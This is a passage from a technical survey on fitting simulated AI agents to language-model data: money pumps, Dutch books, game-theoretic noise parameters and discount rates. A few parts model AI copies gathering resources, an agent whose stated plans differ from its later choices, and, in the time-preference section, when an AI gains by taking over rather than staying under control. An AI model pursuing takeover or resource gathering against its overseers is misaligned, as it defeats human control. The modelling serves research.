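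Gustafsson (2022) agrees in *Money-Pump Arguments* that foresight blocks the standard pump, but gives other versions that work against agents who use foresight. Gustafsson also rejects the defence of making a plan and sticking to it. That debate is about whether a rational agent could have circular preferences, whereas a modeller only needs to predict what one language model will do. The model might detect that it had H two trades ago, flag the fees as suspicious, or refuse to trade at all. A cycle found in separate questions shows where a trader could start, but not how much the model would lose.

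### How many offers a loop takes

Suppose the agent has no memory or foresight and decides on each offer independently. If it accepts a swap with probability p, the trader has to make that offer 1/p times on average. Therefore, a truly circular agent that accepts each swap with probability 0.9 completes the loop in 3/0.9, or about 3.3, offers on average.

The noisy but transitive agent with a cycle rate of 1% (λd ≈ 2.57) picks the worse of two neighbours 7.1% of the time, and H over R 0.58% of the time. In the loop above, it readily trades H for F and F for R, which takes about 1.1 offers each on average. It completes the loop only when it mistakenly accepts H in place of R, which takes about 172 more offers, for a total of about 174.

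A trader would do better going the other way, from R to F to H and back to R. The agent has to make two mistakes about neighbouring options, which take about 14 offers each, but it wants the last swap, so the whole loop takes about 29 offers. The two directions are equally likely in three separate answers, but in a sequence the trader can repeat an offer until the agent makes a mistake, and two moderately rare mistakes take less time than one very rare mistake.

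| Agent | Loop | Offers per loop | Fees per 100 offers, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | H to F to R to H | 3.3 | 90 |
| Noisy but transitive | R to F to H to R | 29 | 10 |
| Noisy but transitive | H to F to R to H | 174 | 1.7 |

These figures don't include the fee's effect on acceptance. A larger fee would make every swap less attractive, so the loops would take longer.

A model with a few truly circular preferences can have the same published cycle rate as an agent that is slightly noisy on every triple. If the model chooses in the circular direction 90% of the time on each pair in a circular triple, separate answers about that triple form a cycle 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). If one triple in 73 is circular and the model is perfectly consistent on the rest, its average cycle rate is 1%, which slight noise on every triple could also produce. Asking about each pair many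 times would reveal the circular triple, but only a sequence of offers would show whether the model loses money on it.

Which agent loses more depends on the trader. If the trader picks one triple at random and keeps trading on it in the more profitable direction, the noisy agent pays about eight times as much on average as the agent with the circular triple. If the trader first searches for the circular triple, the agent that has it pays nearly nine times as much as the noisy agent. A simulation in which other agents learn whom to exploit, and how, therefore needs more information than the average loss.

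### Preference pumps and language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes 2025 work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper that used language models' intransitive preferences to construct money pumps and their incoherent probabilities to construct Dutch books. Chadwick and colleagues also proposed ways to correct the models' outputs afterwards. Their work confirms that a trader can use inconsistent answers to design exploitative trades. But constructing a pump from a model's stated preferences is easier than getting the model to pay for each swap, and a simulation needs data on how often models accept the swaps.

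Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues on theoretical grounds that language models are bound to be exploitable across separate prompts. In one example, a model spreads its probability over several rankings, giving 60% to A over B, 60% to B over C and 60% to C over A. These majorities form a cycle, so even at temperature zero the model would pay for all three swaps.

The argument assumes that the model's answers to different prompts reflect one set of probabilities over rankings, and that these probabilities are spread widely enough. The second assumption does not always hold. In the study of moral principles by Wasson and colleagues, GPT-5.2 followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time in half of its sets of comparisons. Goldstein's argument needs only one circular triple among all the choices a model could face, but a modeller needs to know how common such triples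 are among the choices in the simulation. Goldstein also concedes that a model may avoid the problem within one conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the input.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test of whether a language model would respond to cycles by changing its preferences. The model first chooses between pairs of resources that would help with a problem. The researchers count the cycles in its choices, then ask whether it wants to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle. Its answer could inform a simulation in which agents revise their own preferences, but a model that says it would remove a cycle might still pay for the next swap. The test also doesn't address whether exploitation pushes agents towards coherence.

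### Beliefs that a bookmaker could exploit

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains that money pumps concern preferences, while Dutch books concern beliefs. An agent can rank every outcome consistently and still lose money because its probabilities are inconsistent with each other. A simulated agent should therefore model the two faults separately, with circular preferences affecting how it compares outcomes and belief errors affecting the probabilities it uses to weight them.

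Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured belief errors in 15 models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked 14 questions, each in a separate session, about the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The ranges overlapped. In one case, the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either of the two. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A bookmaker who buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sells a third of a unit of the combined bet profits by 0.011 whatever the stock does.

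To find the best set of bets, Andrews and Sarkar solve

L = max over b of min over ω of Σᵢ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. L is the largest profit the bookmaker can guarantee per unit staked. It also equals the smallest error that could explain the answers, meaning that some coherent set of probabilities is within L of every answer and none is closer.

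This second meaning makes L useful for calibration. Average L ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so on a typical stock and day, at least one of Mistral's 14 forecasts would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Suppose a simulated agent with the usual utilities of 2, 1 and 0 can either take F for certain or make an attempt that leads to R if it succeeds and H if it fails. It should make the attempt if the chance of success is above 50%. An error of 20 points could reverse its decision whenever the correct figure is between 30% and 70%, while an error of 0.2 points could do so only between 49.8% and 50.2%.

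The errors were mostly systematic. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging the repetitions helped only a little. Irrelevant remarks increased its incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came when a user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and when a user expressed optimism about the stock. A simulation should therefore treat belief errors like context shifts rather than sampling noise.

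### One conversation or many

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with forecasts of political, economic and other events. They tested whether three models followed the rules that equivalent descriptions get the same probability, the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up correctly, and broader events get at least as much probability as narrower ones. When the questions were asked in separate chats, a Dutch book was possible in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they were asked in a single dialogue, the share was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

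If preferences behave the same way, a pump built from separate answers would greatly overestimate a model's losses in one long conversation. The estimate might still be accurate for an agent that starts a new session for every task and keeps no record of its trades. But the experiments by Filbry and colleagues are small and cover only beliefs. A model that can make its probabilities add up may still accept a losing series of swaps.

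Measured coherence also depends on how the questions are worded. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tested four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on logically related statements. Within one question format, the median guaranteed profit was between 0.000 and 0.024 per unit staked, below Dragonevskiy's preset threshold of 0.05 for a meaningful effect. When the bookmaker could combine answers to Russian yes/no questions with those to English true/false questions, the average profit was between 0.02 and 0.15. The profit on such a pair is half the difference between the two probabilities, so 0.15 means that a model's probabilities for the same statement differed by 30 percentage points on average.

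The near-zero figures within one format are partly a result of overconfidence. A model that gives 100% to a false statement and 0% to its negation is safe from a Dutch book, although it would lose an ordinary bet. When Dragonevskiy trained a small model to avoid guaranteed losses, some runs ended with a probability near 50% for every statement, which is coherent but uninformative. Modellers should fit an agent's accuracy as well as its guaranteed loss, because guaranteed loss alone cannot distinguish a good forecaster from either kind of model.

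### Beliefs that change over time

A simulated agent also updates its beliefs as it learns. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much an agent can lose if its current forecast differs from the one it expects to make later.

Suppose an agent gives its task a 60% chance of success today. A test tomorrow is equally likely to go well or badly, and the agent will then say 70% or 30%. The average of these is 50%, so its forecasts are inconsistent by ten points. A bookmaker can exploit this with three trades at the agent's own prices:

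- Today, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract that pays $1 if the task succeeds, for 60 cents.
- Also today, the agent accepts 50 cents for a promise to pay whatever that contract is worth tomorrow.
- Tomorrow, the bookmaker buys an identical contract from the agent at the new price, 70 or 30 cents. The agent owes exactly this amount on its promise.

The two contracts cancel out, and the agent has lost 10 cents whether or not the task succeeds.

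In general, the inconsistency D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the current forecast and the expected later forecast give to any event. If the agent must always be able to cover the contracts it has sold, a bookmaker can take at most

D / (1 + D)

of its wealth. With D = 0.1, this is 9.1%. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of trades under these rules can guarantee more.

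Their main experiments use other kinds of statistical model, so they do not give a value of D for a language model. A modeller could measure one by asking the language model for a forecast, the probability of each test result, and a new forecast after each result. The bound would then limit the guaranteed loss from one update, but not the losses from inaccurate forecasts, which can occur even when forecasts are perfectly consistent over time.

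### Budgets wasted by inconsistent purchases

Economists often measure inconsistency from what people buy at different prices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example in which a consumer buys one basket for $11 when a second basket would have cost $8. At other prices, the consumer buys the second basket for $9 when the first would have cost $7. The first purchase implies that the consumer prefers the first basket to the second, and the later purchase implies the reverse.

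A trader who bought the opposite basket each time would spend $15 and could sell the consumer its chosen baskets for $20. The $5 profit is 25% of the consumer's spending. Afriat's index, also called the "critical cost efficiency index", measures the same inconsistency as the largest fraction to which every budget can be scaled so that the contradictions disappear. Here it is 7/9, or 0.78, because this reduces the second budget to $7, which is just enough to buy the first basket. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), interpret the remainder, here 22%, as the most that the consumer loses through inconsistent choices.

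Andrews explains that economists look for these contradictions because of a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967: a set of purchases is free of them if and only if some utility function would produce all the purchases. Once a language model passes, no further test of the same data can show that it was not maximizing utility. Andrews therefore proposes using such tests to evaluate and train models, since the tests require no correct answers. But many utility functions can fit the same purchases, and a model with harmful objectives can pass as easily as one with good objectives. A perfect score would justify modelling those purchases with a fixed-objective agent, but it would not determine which objective to give the agent.

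The best-known result for a language model dates from 2023, when, as Andrews reports, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four tasks, higher than for people in comparable experiments. *GARP-EFM* (2026), by Aguiar and Kashaev, uses a separate dataset of 154 consumers who each faced 50 budgets. Only 13% of them were fully consistent, and their average index was 0.870. The GPT-3.5 and consumer averages come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more consistent GPT-3.5 was.

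Andrews also points out that the GPT-3.5 tasks had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which gave the model few opportunities to contradict itself. An agent can also earn a perfect score by following a simple rule, such as always spending half its money on each good, because its purchases will match those of a utility maximizer whatever the prices. Consistency may depend on the role a model is given, too. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "economist" made models' purchases substantially less consistent.

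Neither measure is an ideal fitting target. Afriat's index can equal one despite a contradiction if a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget, though Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids this. Money-pump measures detect every contradiction, but they can jump after a tiny change in a purchase, which makes them awkward for a program that adjusts parameters in small steps. A modeller could fit the agents to the purchases themselves and use both measures as checks.

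### Fitting an agent to its losses

For a money pump, the natural measure is loss per offer, which is the total of the fees paid divided by the number of offers. The modeller gives the simulated agent the same offers as the language model and adjusts its parameters until the losses match. One possible rule for the log-odds that an agent holding x accepts y at a fee f is

λ(U(y) − U(x) − wf) + g(x,y) − mn

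The weight w converts money into utility, and g(x,y) is the shift that allows circular preferences. The variable n is the number of loops completed so far in the conversation, and m sets how much the memory of them reduces acceptance. If m is zero, the agent never learns from its losses. An agent that plans ahead would need a different rule, because its response to an offer depends on the offers it expects next.

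Total loss alone can't identify these parameters. A circular agent that goes round the loop once and then refuses every offer pays three fees in 100 offers. The noisy transitive agent, starting from H and facing the slower loop, pays about 3.7 fees on average. But the circular agent pays all its fees within the first few offers, while the noisy one usually pays two at the start and any others much later. The modeller should therefore fit the whole sequence of acceptances and refusals. Varying the fee would identify w, and running the loop in both directions would help separate g from ordinary noise.

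The studies above do not provide such sequences. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, treated stated probabilities as prices, but their models never placed a bet, and a model that gives a probability of 40% might not trade at that price. A suitable experiment would record every offer, fee and response, once in a continuing conversation and once with a new session for each offer. Some runs would tell the model which offers were coming, and the experiment would include actions such as handing back control as well as goods and money. According to Andrews, nobody appears to have tested beliefs and preferences together by checking whether a language model's allocations across uncertain payoffs fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

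Without these data, a modeller can run the simulation once with m at zero and once with m high enough that the agent stops after one loop. If the results differ, they depend on m, which the modeller cannot measure by asking separate questions.

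## Sensitivity to payoffs in games

A trader running a money pump follows a fixed plan, but most simulated agents face other agents that respond to them, so the value of an action depends on what the others do. Researchers can still estimate the choice sensitivity λ from play in these games if they make an assumption about what each player expects the others to do.

### Quantal response equilibrium

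The usual assumption is quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In a QRE, each player chooses by softmax over expected payoffs, and each player's expectations about the others match how they choose.

Suppose two copies of an AI system share a limited pool of computing power. Each copy either gathers resources (R) or finishes its task (F), with these payoffs:

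| | Other copy picks R | Other copy picks F |
|---|---|---|
| This copy picks R | 0 | 4 |
| This copy picks F | 1 | 2 |

If the other copy picks R with probability p, then R is worth 4(1 − p) and F is worth p + 2(1 − p), so R is ahead by 2 − 3p. If both copies behave alike, p must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2 − 3p)))

In the solution, each copy picks R 57% of the time at λ = 1 and 63% of the time at λ = 5. Raising λ has little effect because R becomes less valuable the more often both copies pick it. Against an opponent that chose by coin toss, an agent with λ = 5 would pick R 92% of the time.

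At λ = 5 there are also two lopsided solutions, in which one copy picks R almost always and the other less than 1% of the time. Both copies pick R and get nothing in 40% of rounds under the even solution, but in less than 1% of rounds under the lopsided ones, so a modeller who knows λ exactly still has to choose a solution. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) starts from random play at λ = 0 and follows the solution as λ rises, which in this game leads to the even one.

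### Estimating λ from play

As with pairwise choices, researchers look for the λ that makes the observed moves most probable. In the example, that λ is the log-odds of R divided by 2 − 3p. It is 2.0 if the copies pick R 60% of the time and 12 if they pick it 65% of the time. Above two-thirds, no positive λ fits the even solution. With 100 choices, the standard error is about five percentage points, so an observed share of 60% is compatible with any λ from about 0.6 to 12. A game in which the expected payoffs remain far apart would give a much better estimate.

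Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, estimated λ for language models from two games, part of a set of 1,855 games among seven models. The first is a bluffing game in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The second is a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

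| Model | Bluffs on numbers 1 to 3 | λ, bluffing game | λ, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.11 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.77 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.62 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 73% | 0.53 | 0 |

A simulated agent with λ = 0 would cooperate in half of all rounds, but the real models cooperated in about 90%. The estimate of λ is zero whenever a model's chosen actions were worth no more than random ones under the formula used in the fit. Here the zero estimate probably results from a formula that undervalues cooperation, so it is weak evidence of how randomly the models acted.

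The estimates from the bluffing game have a similar weakness. They use utilities from an earlier description of the game, in which players earned the number they claimed plus a bonus for bluffing. In the game the models played, the higher claim earned a flat 3 points.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether QRE could predict held-out decisions to bluff or be honest. A single fixed bluffing rate predicted these decisions better for all five models. For GPT-4o mini, the fixed rate gave the observed choices a typical probability of 70%, while QRE did no better than a coin toss. Claude 4.5 Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 than with a 1, whereas players in the equilibrium the researchers computed always bluff with a 1 and never with a 3.

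More data would not solve this, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun recovered λ accurately from as few as 18 games when they simulated players that followed their formula. They therefore treat λ as a summary of how one utility formula fits one model's choices in one game, and warn against reading it as a property of the model.

The researchers' first release, from March 2026, gave Kimi K2 a misleading λ of 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma. The model had used up its token limit on hidden reasoning, which left 78% of its answers empty, and the program recorded each empty answer as a defection. The researchers have since withdrawn the estimate. Anyone who uses a published λ should check that the researchers inspected the raw answers.

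### The unit problem

As in preference tests, λ means little without its units, because multiplying every payoff by s divides λ by s. A λ of 1 for payoffs in dollars becomes 0.01 for the same payoffs in cents.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun remove the units from λ by multiplying it by the average range of utilities in a decision, which gives 3.80 for GPT-4o mini and 1.77 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Using the rescaled value in a game with higher stakes assumes that only relative payoffs matter. If the actual stakes rise a hundredfold, a fixed λ predicts that errors almost vanish, while a fixed rescaled λ predicts no change. Only an experiment that varies the stakes can show which prediction is closer for a given model.

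*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which companies decide how much computation to spend on each answer. Users choose among companies by softmax, with quality minus price as the utility. The parameter β sets how sensitive users are to differences in utility, so it describes the users and not the language models. Experiments on people had put β between 4 and 16 for utilities scaled from 0 to 1. User values in the simulation were around $0.005, so the researchers divided that range by 0.005, which gave 800 to 3,200, and set β to 1,000.

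The number is equivalent to 5 on the human scale, although it looks much larger. Users' choices still vary widely across the range. If one of two companies offers an extra tenth of a cent of value, it wins 69% of users at β = 800 and 96% at β = 3,200.

The conversion also treats a typical value as the full width of the scale, although softmax depends only on differences between offers. If the best and worst offers were $0.002 apart, the same human estimates would convert to β values between 2,000 and 8,000. Artola Velasco and colleagues also write that each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.008 in their main example, but values of half a cent are possible only if $0.008 is the value of 100% accuracy. Taken literally, the stated rate would make β about a hundred times too large. They report qualitatively similar results at other values of β, which is more reassuring than the conversion.

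### Fixed steps of reasoning

Models may use level-k reasoning instead of weighing payoffs as QRE assumes. In a level-k account, a level-0 player follows a simple habit or chooses at random, and a player at each higher level picks the best response to the level below. In the computing-power game, a level-1 copy expects the other copy to choose at random and always picks R, while a level-2 copy expects R and always picks F. Two level-1 copies would therefore clash in every round, while two level-2 copies would never clash, so the choice between this account and QRE can matter more than the value of λ.

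Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues for this account using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses about 33. Players at levels 2 and 3 expect the others to play one level below them, and guess about 22 and 15. People's guesses were spread over several levels, but each model mostly guessed one or two numbers. Raising the temperature widened the spread around a model's usual guess without producing a mixture of levels. Guesses generally fell as model size increased.

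The largest model is one of the exceptions, since it guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This is less than one step of reasoning from a starting point of 50, but two steps from 100, because it is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100. The level assigned to a model therefore depends on the starting point the researcher assumes.

In Teo's other game, players contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but generally did not cut its contribution in a known final round. Teo concludes that models recall a response suited to the type of game instead of working one out from the current round. However, a selfish player at level 1 or above would contribute nothing in any round, so these contributions measure cooperativeness at least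 as much as depth of reasoning. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models do defect at the end, so a simulation of current systems should not assume a fixed level.

Depth and noise can also occur together. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fits 22 models' choices in 13 games with a mixture of reasoning levels. λ grows in proportion to depth, so a level-2 player is twice as sensitive to payoffs as a level-1 player. The paper estimates the average depth and the rate of growth separately for each game. A symmetric two-by-two game yields only one choice share, which cannot determine both.

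### Correlated choices

QRE also assumes that players' random choices are independent. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed an alternative that drops this assumption. It builds on correlated equilibrium, in which an imaginary mediator draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player their part of it. No player can gain by disobeying. In the new version, players may forgo some gain by obeying, up to a limit for each player and action. The model uses the most random joint distribution within these limits.

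The researchers collected 201,600 choices by six GPT-5-series models in twelve two-by-two games, and added published data on people. The table shows the average mismatch between fitted and observed play, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit.

| Players | QRE | Correlated version |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Two AI models | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| A person and an AI model | 0.089 | 0.100 |

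For AI models the improvement is only 3%, even though the correlated version has four adjustable limits in these games and QRE has one parameter, λ. With three players the improvement was 22%, again on the data used for fitting. The mixed pairs never played each other, so the researchers multiplied the two sides' separate choice shares, which makes the choices independent by construction and favours QRE.

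The first column matters more for calibration. The researchers refitted λ for every game and pairing, yet QRE's mismatch was about 26 times as large for AI models as for people. A better account of AI play probably needs more than correlation, since two models answering fixed prompts in separate sessions cannot coordinate their random choices. When copies share a context, a modeller can represent the correlation directly with a shared context shift.

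### Data that would separate depth from noise

Changing a payoff helps distinguish between the accounts because they predict different responses. For example, the reward for picking R against F in the computing-power game could rise from 4 to 5.

| Agent | Picks R at a reward of 4 | Picks R at a reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| QRE, λ = 1 | 57% | 62% |
| Level 1, λ = 1 | 62% | 73% |
| Level 2, λ = 1 | 53% | 52% |
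| Level 1, no noise | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2, no noise | 0% | 0% |

Choice shares alone may still not be enough to tell the agents apart. A QRE agent with λ = 3.8 also picks R 62% of the time at the lower reward and 70% at the higher one. Distinguishing it from the noisy level-1 agent would take thousands of choices.

A more efficient experiment would control what the model expects its opponent to do. The researcher first tells the model that its opponent is a program that picks R half the time. The model then doesn't need to reason about another player, and its choices at several payoffs give λ directly. Next, the model plays a copy of itself. If λ is 1 and the model now picks R 62% of the time, it is acting as if the copy picks R half the time, which fits level 1. If it picks R 57% of the time, its expectations match the copy's behaviour, which fits QRE. The researcher can also ask the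 model what it expects the copy to do, though its answer may not match the belief it acts on.

Games with many options, such as the guessing game, provide a further check if researchers publish every guess. Reasoning depth produces clusters of guesses near 33 and 22, while noise spreads guesses around one value. The individual guesses are needed to distinguish the two because either could produce an average of 37.

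### Reusing an estimate

A λ from one game is a poor default for another simulation. The same five models had values between 0.53 and 1.11 in one game and zero in the other, a difference that no change of units can remove. Wording can also change play. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in more formal terms, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's stayed at 59%. Reusing an estimate is reasonable only if the new simulation has similar choices, payoffs, instructions and opponents, and the estimate has predicted held-out play. Otherwise the modeller should collect new choices or run the simulation over a wide range of λ.

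A λ estimated from pairwise preference questions should match one estimated from games only if both estimates use the same utilities, units, temperature and reasoning settings, and the researcher knows what the model expects its opponents to do. For example, the level-1 agent above has a true λ of 1, but a researcher who assumed QRE would get its expectations wrong and estimate 3.8. Fits to games also usually treat points as utility, so a model that gives weight to the other player's payoff can appear insensitive to payoffs.

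Comparing models by ratio avoids the unit problem. GPT-4o mini was 1.2 times as sensitive as Claude 4.5 Haiku in Buchanan and Foster's investment choices and 2.1 times as sensitive in the bluffing game. The order is the same in both, but this is very weak evidence of a common trait because it rests on two models and a mismatched payoff formula. A fairer test would present the game against the 50–50 program twice, once as a game and once as a plain choice between two gambles with the same payoffs. If the two values of λ still differed, the modeller would need a separate λ for games.

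## Time preferences and long horizons

In the games above, payoffs arrive as soon as the players move. An agent that invests, waits for approval or stockpiles resources gives something up now for a payoff later, so its behaviour also depends on how it discounts delayed rewards. Researchers have measured this in language models by asking them to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The estimated discount rates range from about 4% a year to rates so high that almost no reward a year away is worth waiting for.

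### Two discount curves

The hyperbolic formula given earlier, amount / (1 + k × delay), has an exponential counterpart, amount × γ^delay. Exponential discounting removes the same fraction of a reward's remaining value with each extra year of delay, while under hyperbolic discounting that fraction shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 0.0016 per day, the first year of delay removes 37% of the value and the tenth removes 9% of what is left.

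As a result, a hyperbolic agent can change its mind just because time passes. With the same k, $150 in a year is worth $95 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $100 is worth $63 and the $150 is worth $69, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. It switches to the $100 when that payment is about 105 days away. An exponential agent never switches, because the extra delay reduces both values by the same proportion.

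In the three-option example, suppose gathering resources (R) yields 2 units, finishing the task (F) yields 1 unit twelve rounds earlier, and k is 0.1 per round. The agent prefers R until the reward from F is two rounds away, and F after that. If a developer asked about its plans five rounds before F's reward, the agent would sincerely answer R and later choose F. The modeller also has to decide whether the agent foresees this reversal, since an agent that does might give up some reward to remove F in advance.

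The choice of discount curve can also determine whether an AI gains from a takeover. In Saklakov's model, with a reward of r per step, a 1% chance of shutdown, a takeover cost of C and γ = 1/1.1, staying under control and taking over are both worth 10r before the cost, so the AI never gains by taking over. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 discounts a reward one step away by the same amount. But if it decides once, at the start of a run of 1,000 steps, control is worth 20.6r and takeover is worth 45.7r − C, so it gains from takeover if C is less than about 25r. In a run of 10,000 steps, it gains if C is less than about 48r. This limit keeps rising with the length of the run because the hyperbolic values of a constant reward add up to an infinite total, so a modeller who uses this curve must also choose an end date.

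### The shape of the curve

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, using forced choices like those in their utility fits. For each delay, they estimated the indifference point, the delayed sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve matched GPT-4o's indifference points closely, and an exponential curve did not. The hyperbolic curve also fit larger models better, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the curve's shape alone does not show this, because a hyperbolic agent with a large discount parameter k cares little about anything beyond the next few days.

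In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They found the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices, which ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reliability score, which equals 1 if every choice fits a single rate, tended to be higher for more recent models, with 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.98 for GPT-5.

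An exponential discounter has the same implied discount rate at every delay, while a hyperbolic discounter's rate falls as the delay grows. The table compares two models' measured rates with hyperbolic curves matched to them at one month, assuming continuous compounding. The fourth column shows an alternative for Gemini, a constant 10.5% interest rate plus a fixed $1.20 charge for any delay.

| Delay | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Hyperbolic curve | Interest plus fixed charge | GPT-5 | Hyperbolic curve |
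|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 6 months | 12.4% | 23.6% | 12.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1 year | 12.0% | 22.4% | 11.6% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 5 years | 9.0% | 16.2% | 10.6% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Gemini's discount rate halves between delays of one month and six months, which is much too fast for a hyperbolic curve. The fixed charge fits better, which supports a suggestion by Fish and colleagues that models may account for the trouble of a later payment. In one answer, Gemini turned down $105 in a month partly because keeping track of the payment would cost most users more than the extra $5. A simulated agent with a fixed charge would be reluctant to wait at all, but would discount long delays almost exponentially.

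For GPT-5, a constant 5% annual discount rate fits about as well as the hyperbolic curve. A reward five years away keeps 78% of its full value under the constant rate and 79% under the hyperbolic curve, but a reward fifty years away keeps 8% and 27%. Choices over five years therefore cannot determine how the simulated agent should treat the distant future.

For other models, both curves may be unsuitable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the premium for waiting, and found that most of the models tested, including several reasoning models, did not respond with the consistency that discounting requires. A modeller could still fit k to such choices, but the simulated agent would then respond smoothly to changes that have no effect or an erratic effect on the real model's choices.

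### Patience compared with people's

The early studies found language models impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they were survey participants paid in tokens, and offered them 1,000 tokens in a month or a larger number 2 to 37 months from now. GPT-3.5 was no more willing to wait when the interest on offer rose from 5% to 200% a year. GPT-4 responded to interest, but its estimated discount rate was above 100% a year in all 22 languages tested. The human studies Goli and Singh cite found rates below 100%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its rate, but in many languages it stayed above 100%.

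Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They fitted a hyperbolic curve for each model that passed a basic consistency test, and all of these models discounted the future more steeply than people did.

More recent results appear to reverse this. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard psychological test with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The estimated k was 0.0016 per day for Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-8B and 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.013 for human controls.

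The same study tried a second method on the two Qwen models. For each question, the researchers held the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the delayed sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model's answer changed. The mean k was 0.076 for Qwen3-4B and 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, about 30 and 50 times the questionnaire results. Even these averages leave out questions where the search found no switching point, including 19 of the 27 for Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week.

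The next table converts the estimates to a common scale, the share of a reward's value that remains after a one-year delay.

| Respondent | Published estimate | Value left after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, choosing for a user | 4.7% a year | 95% |
| People in two Danish studies cited by Goli and Singh | 25% and 28% a year | 80% and 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | k = 0.0016 per day | 63% |
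| GPT-4, in English with dollars | 119% a year | 46% |
| Human controls, questionnaire | k = 0.013 per day | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B, switching points | mean k = 0.084 per day | 3% |

GPT-4 looked impatient in 2023 but looks more patient than the human controls in the 2026 study. The apparent reversal is therefore at least partly due to a different human benchmark. Models may also have become more patient, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered different questions in different roles, so the gap between them could have other causes.

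### Why the instruments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the lists of choices. The Kirby questionnaire has nine levels of k, each roughly 2.5 times the one before, so it can only place a respondent between two levels. The value 0.0016 is the geometric mean of 0.0010 and 0.0025. Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-8B fell into the same band, but their discount rates could differ by more than a factor of two.

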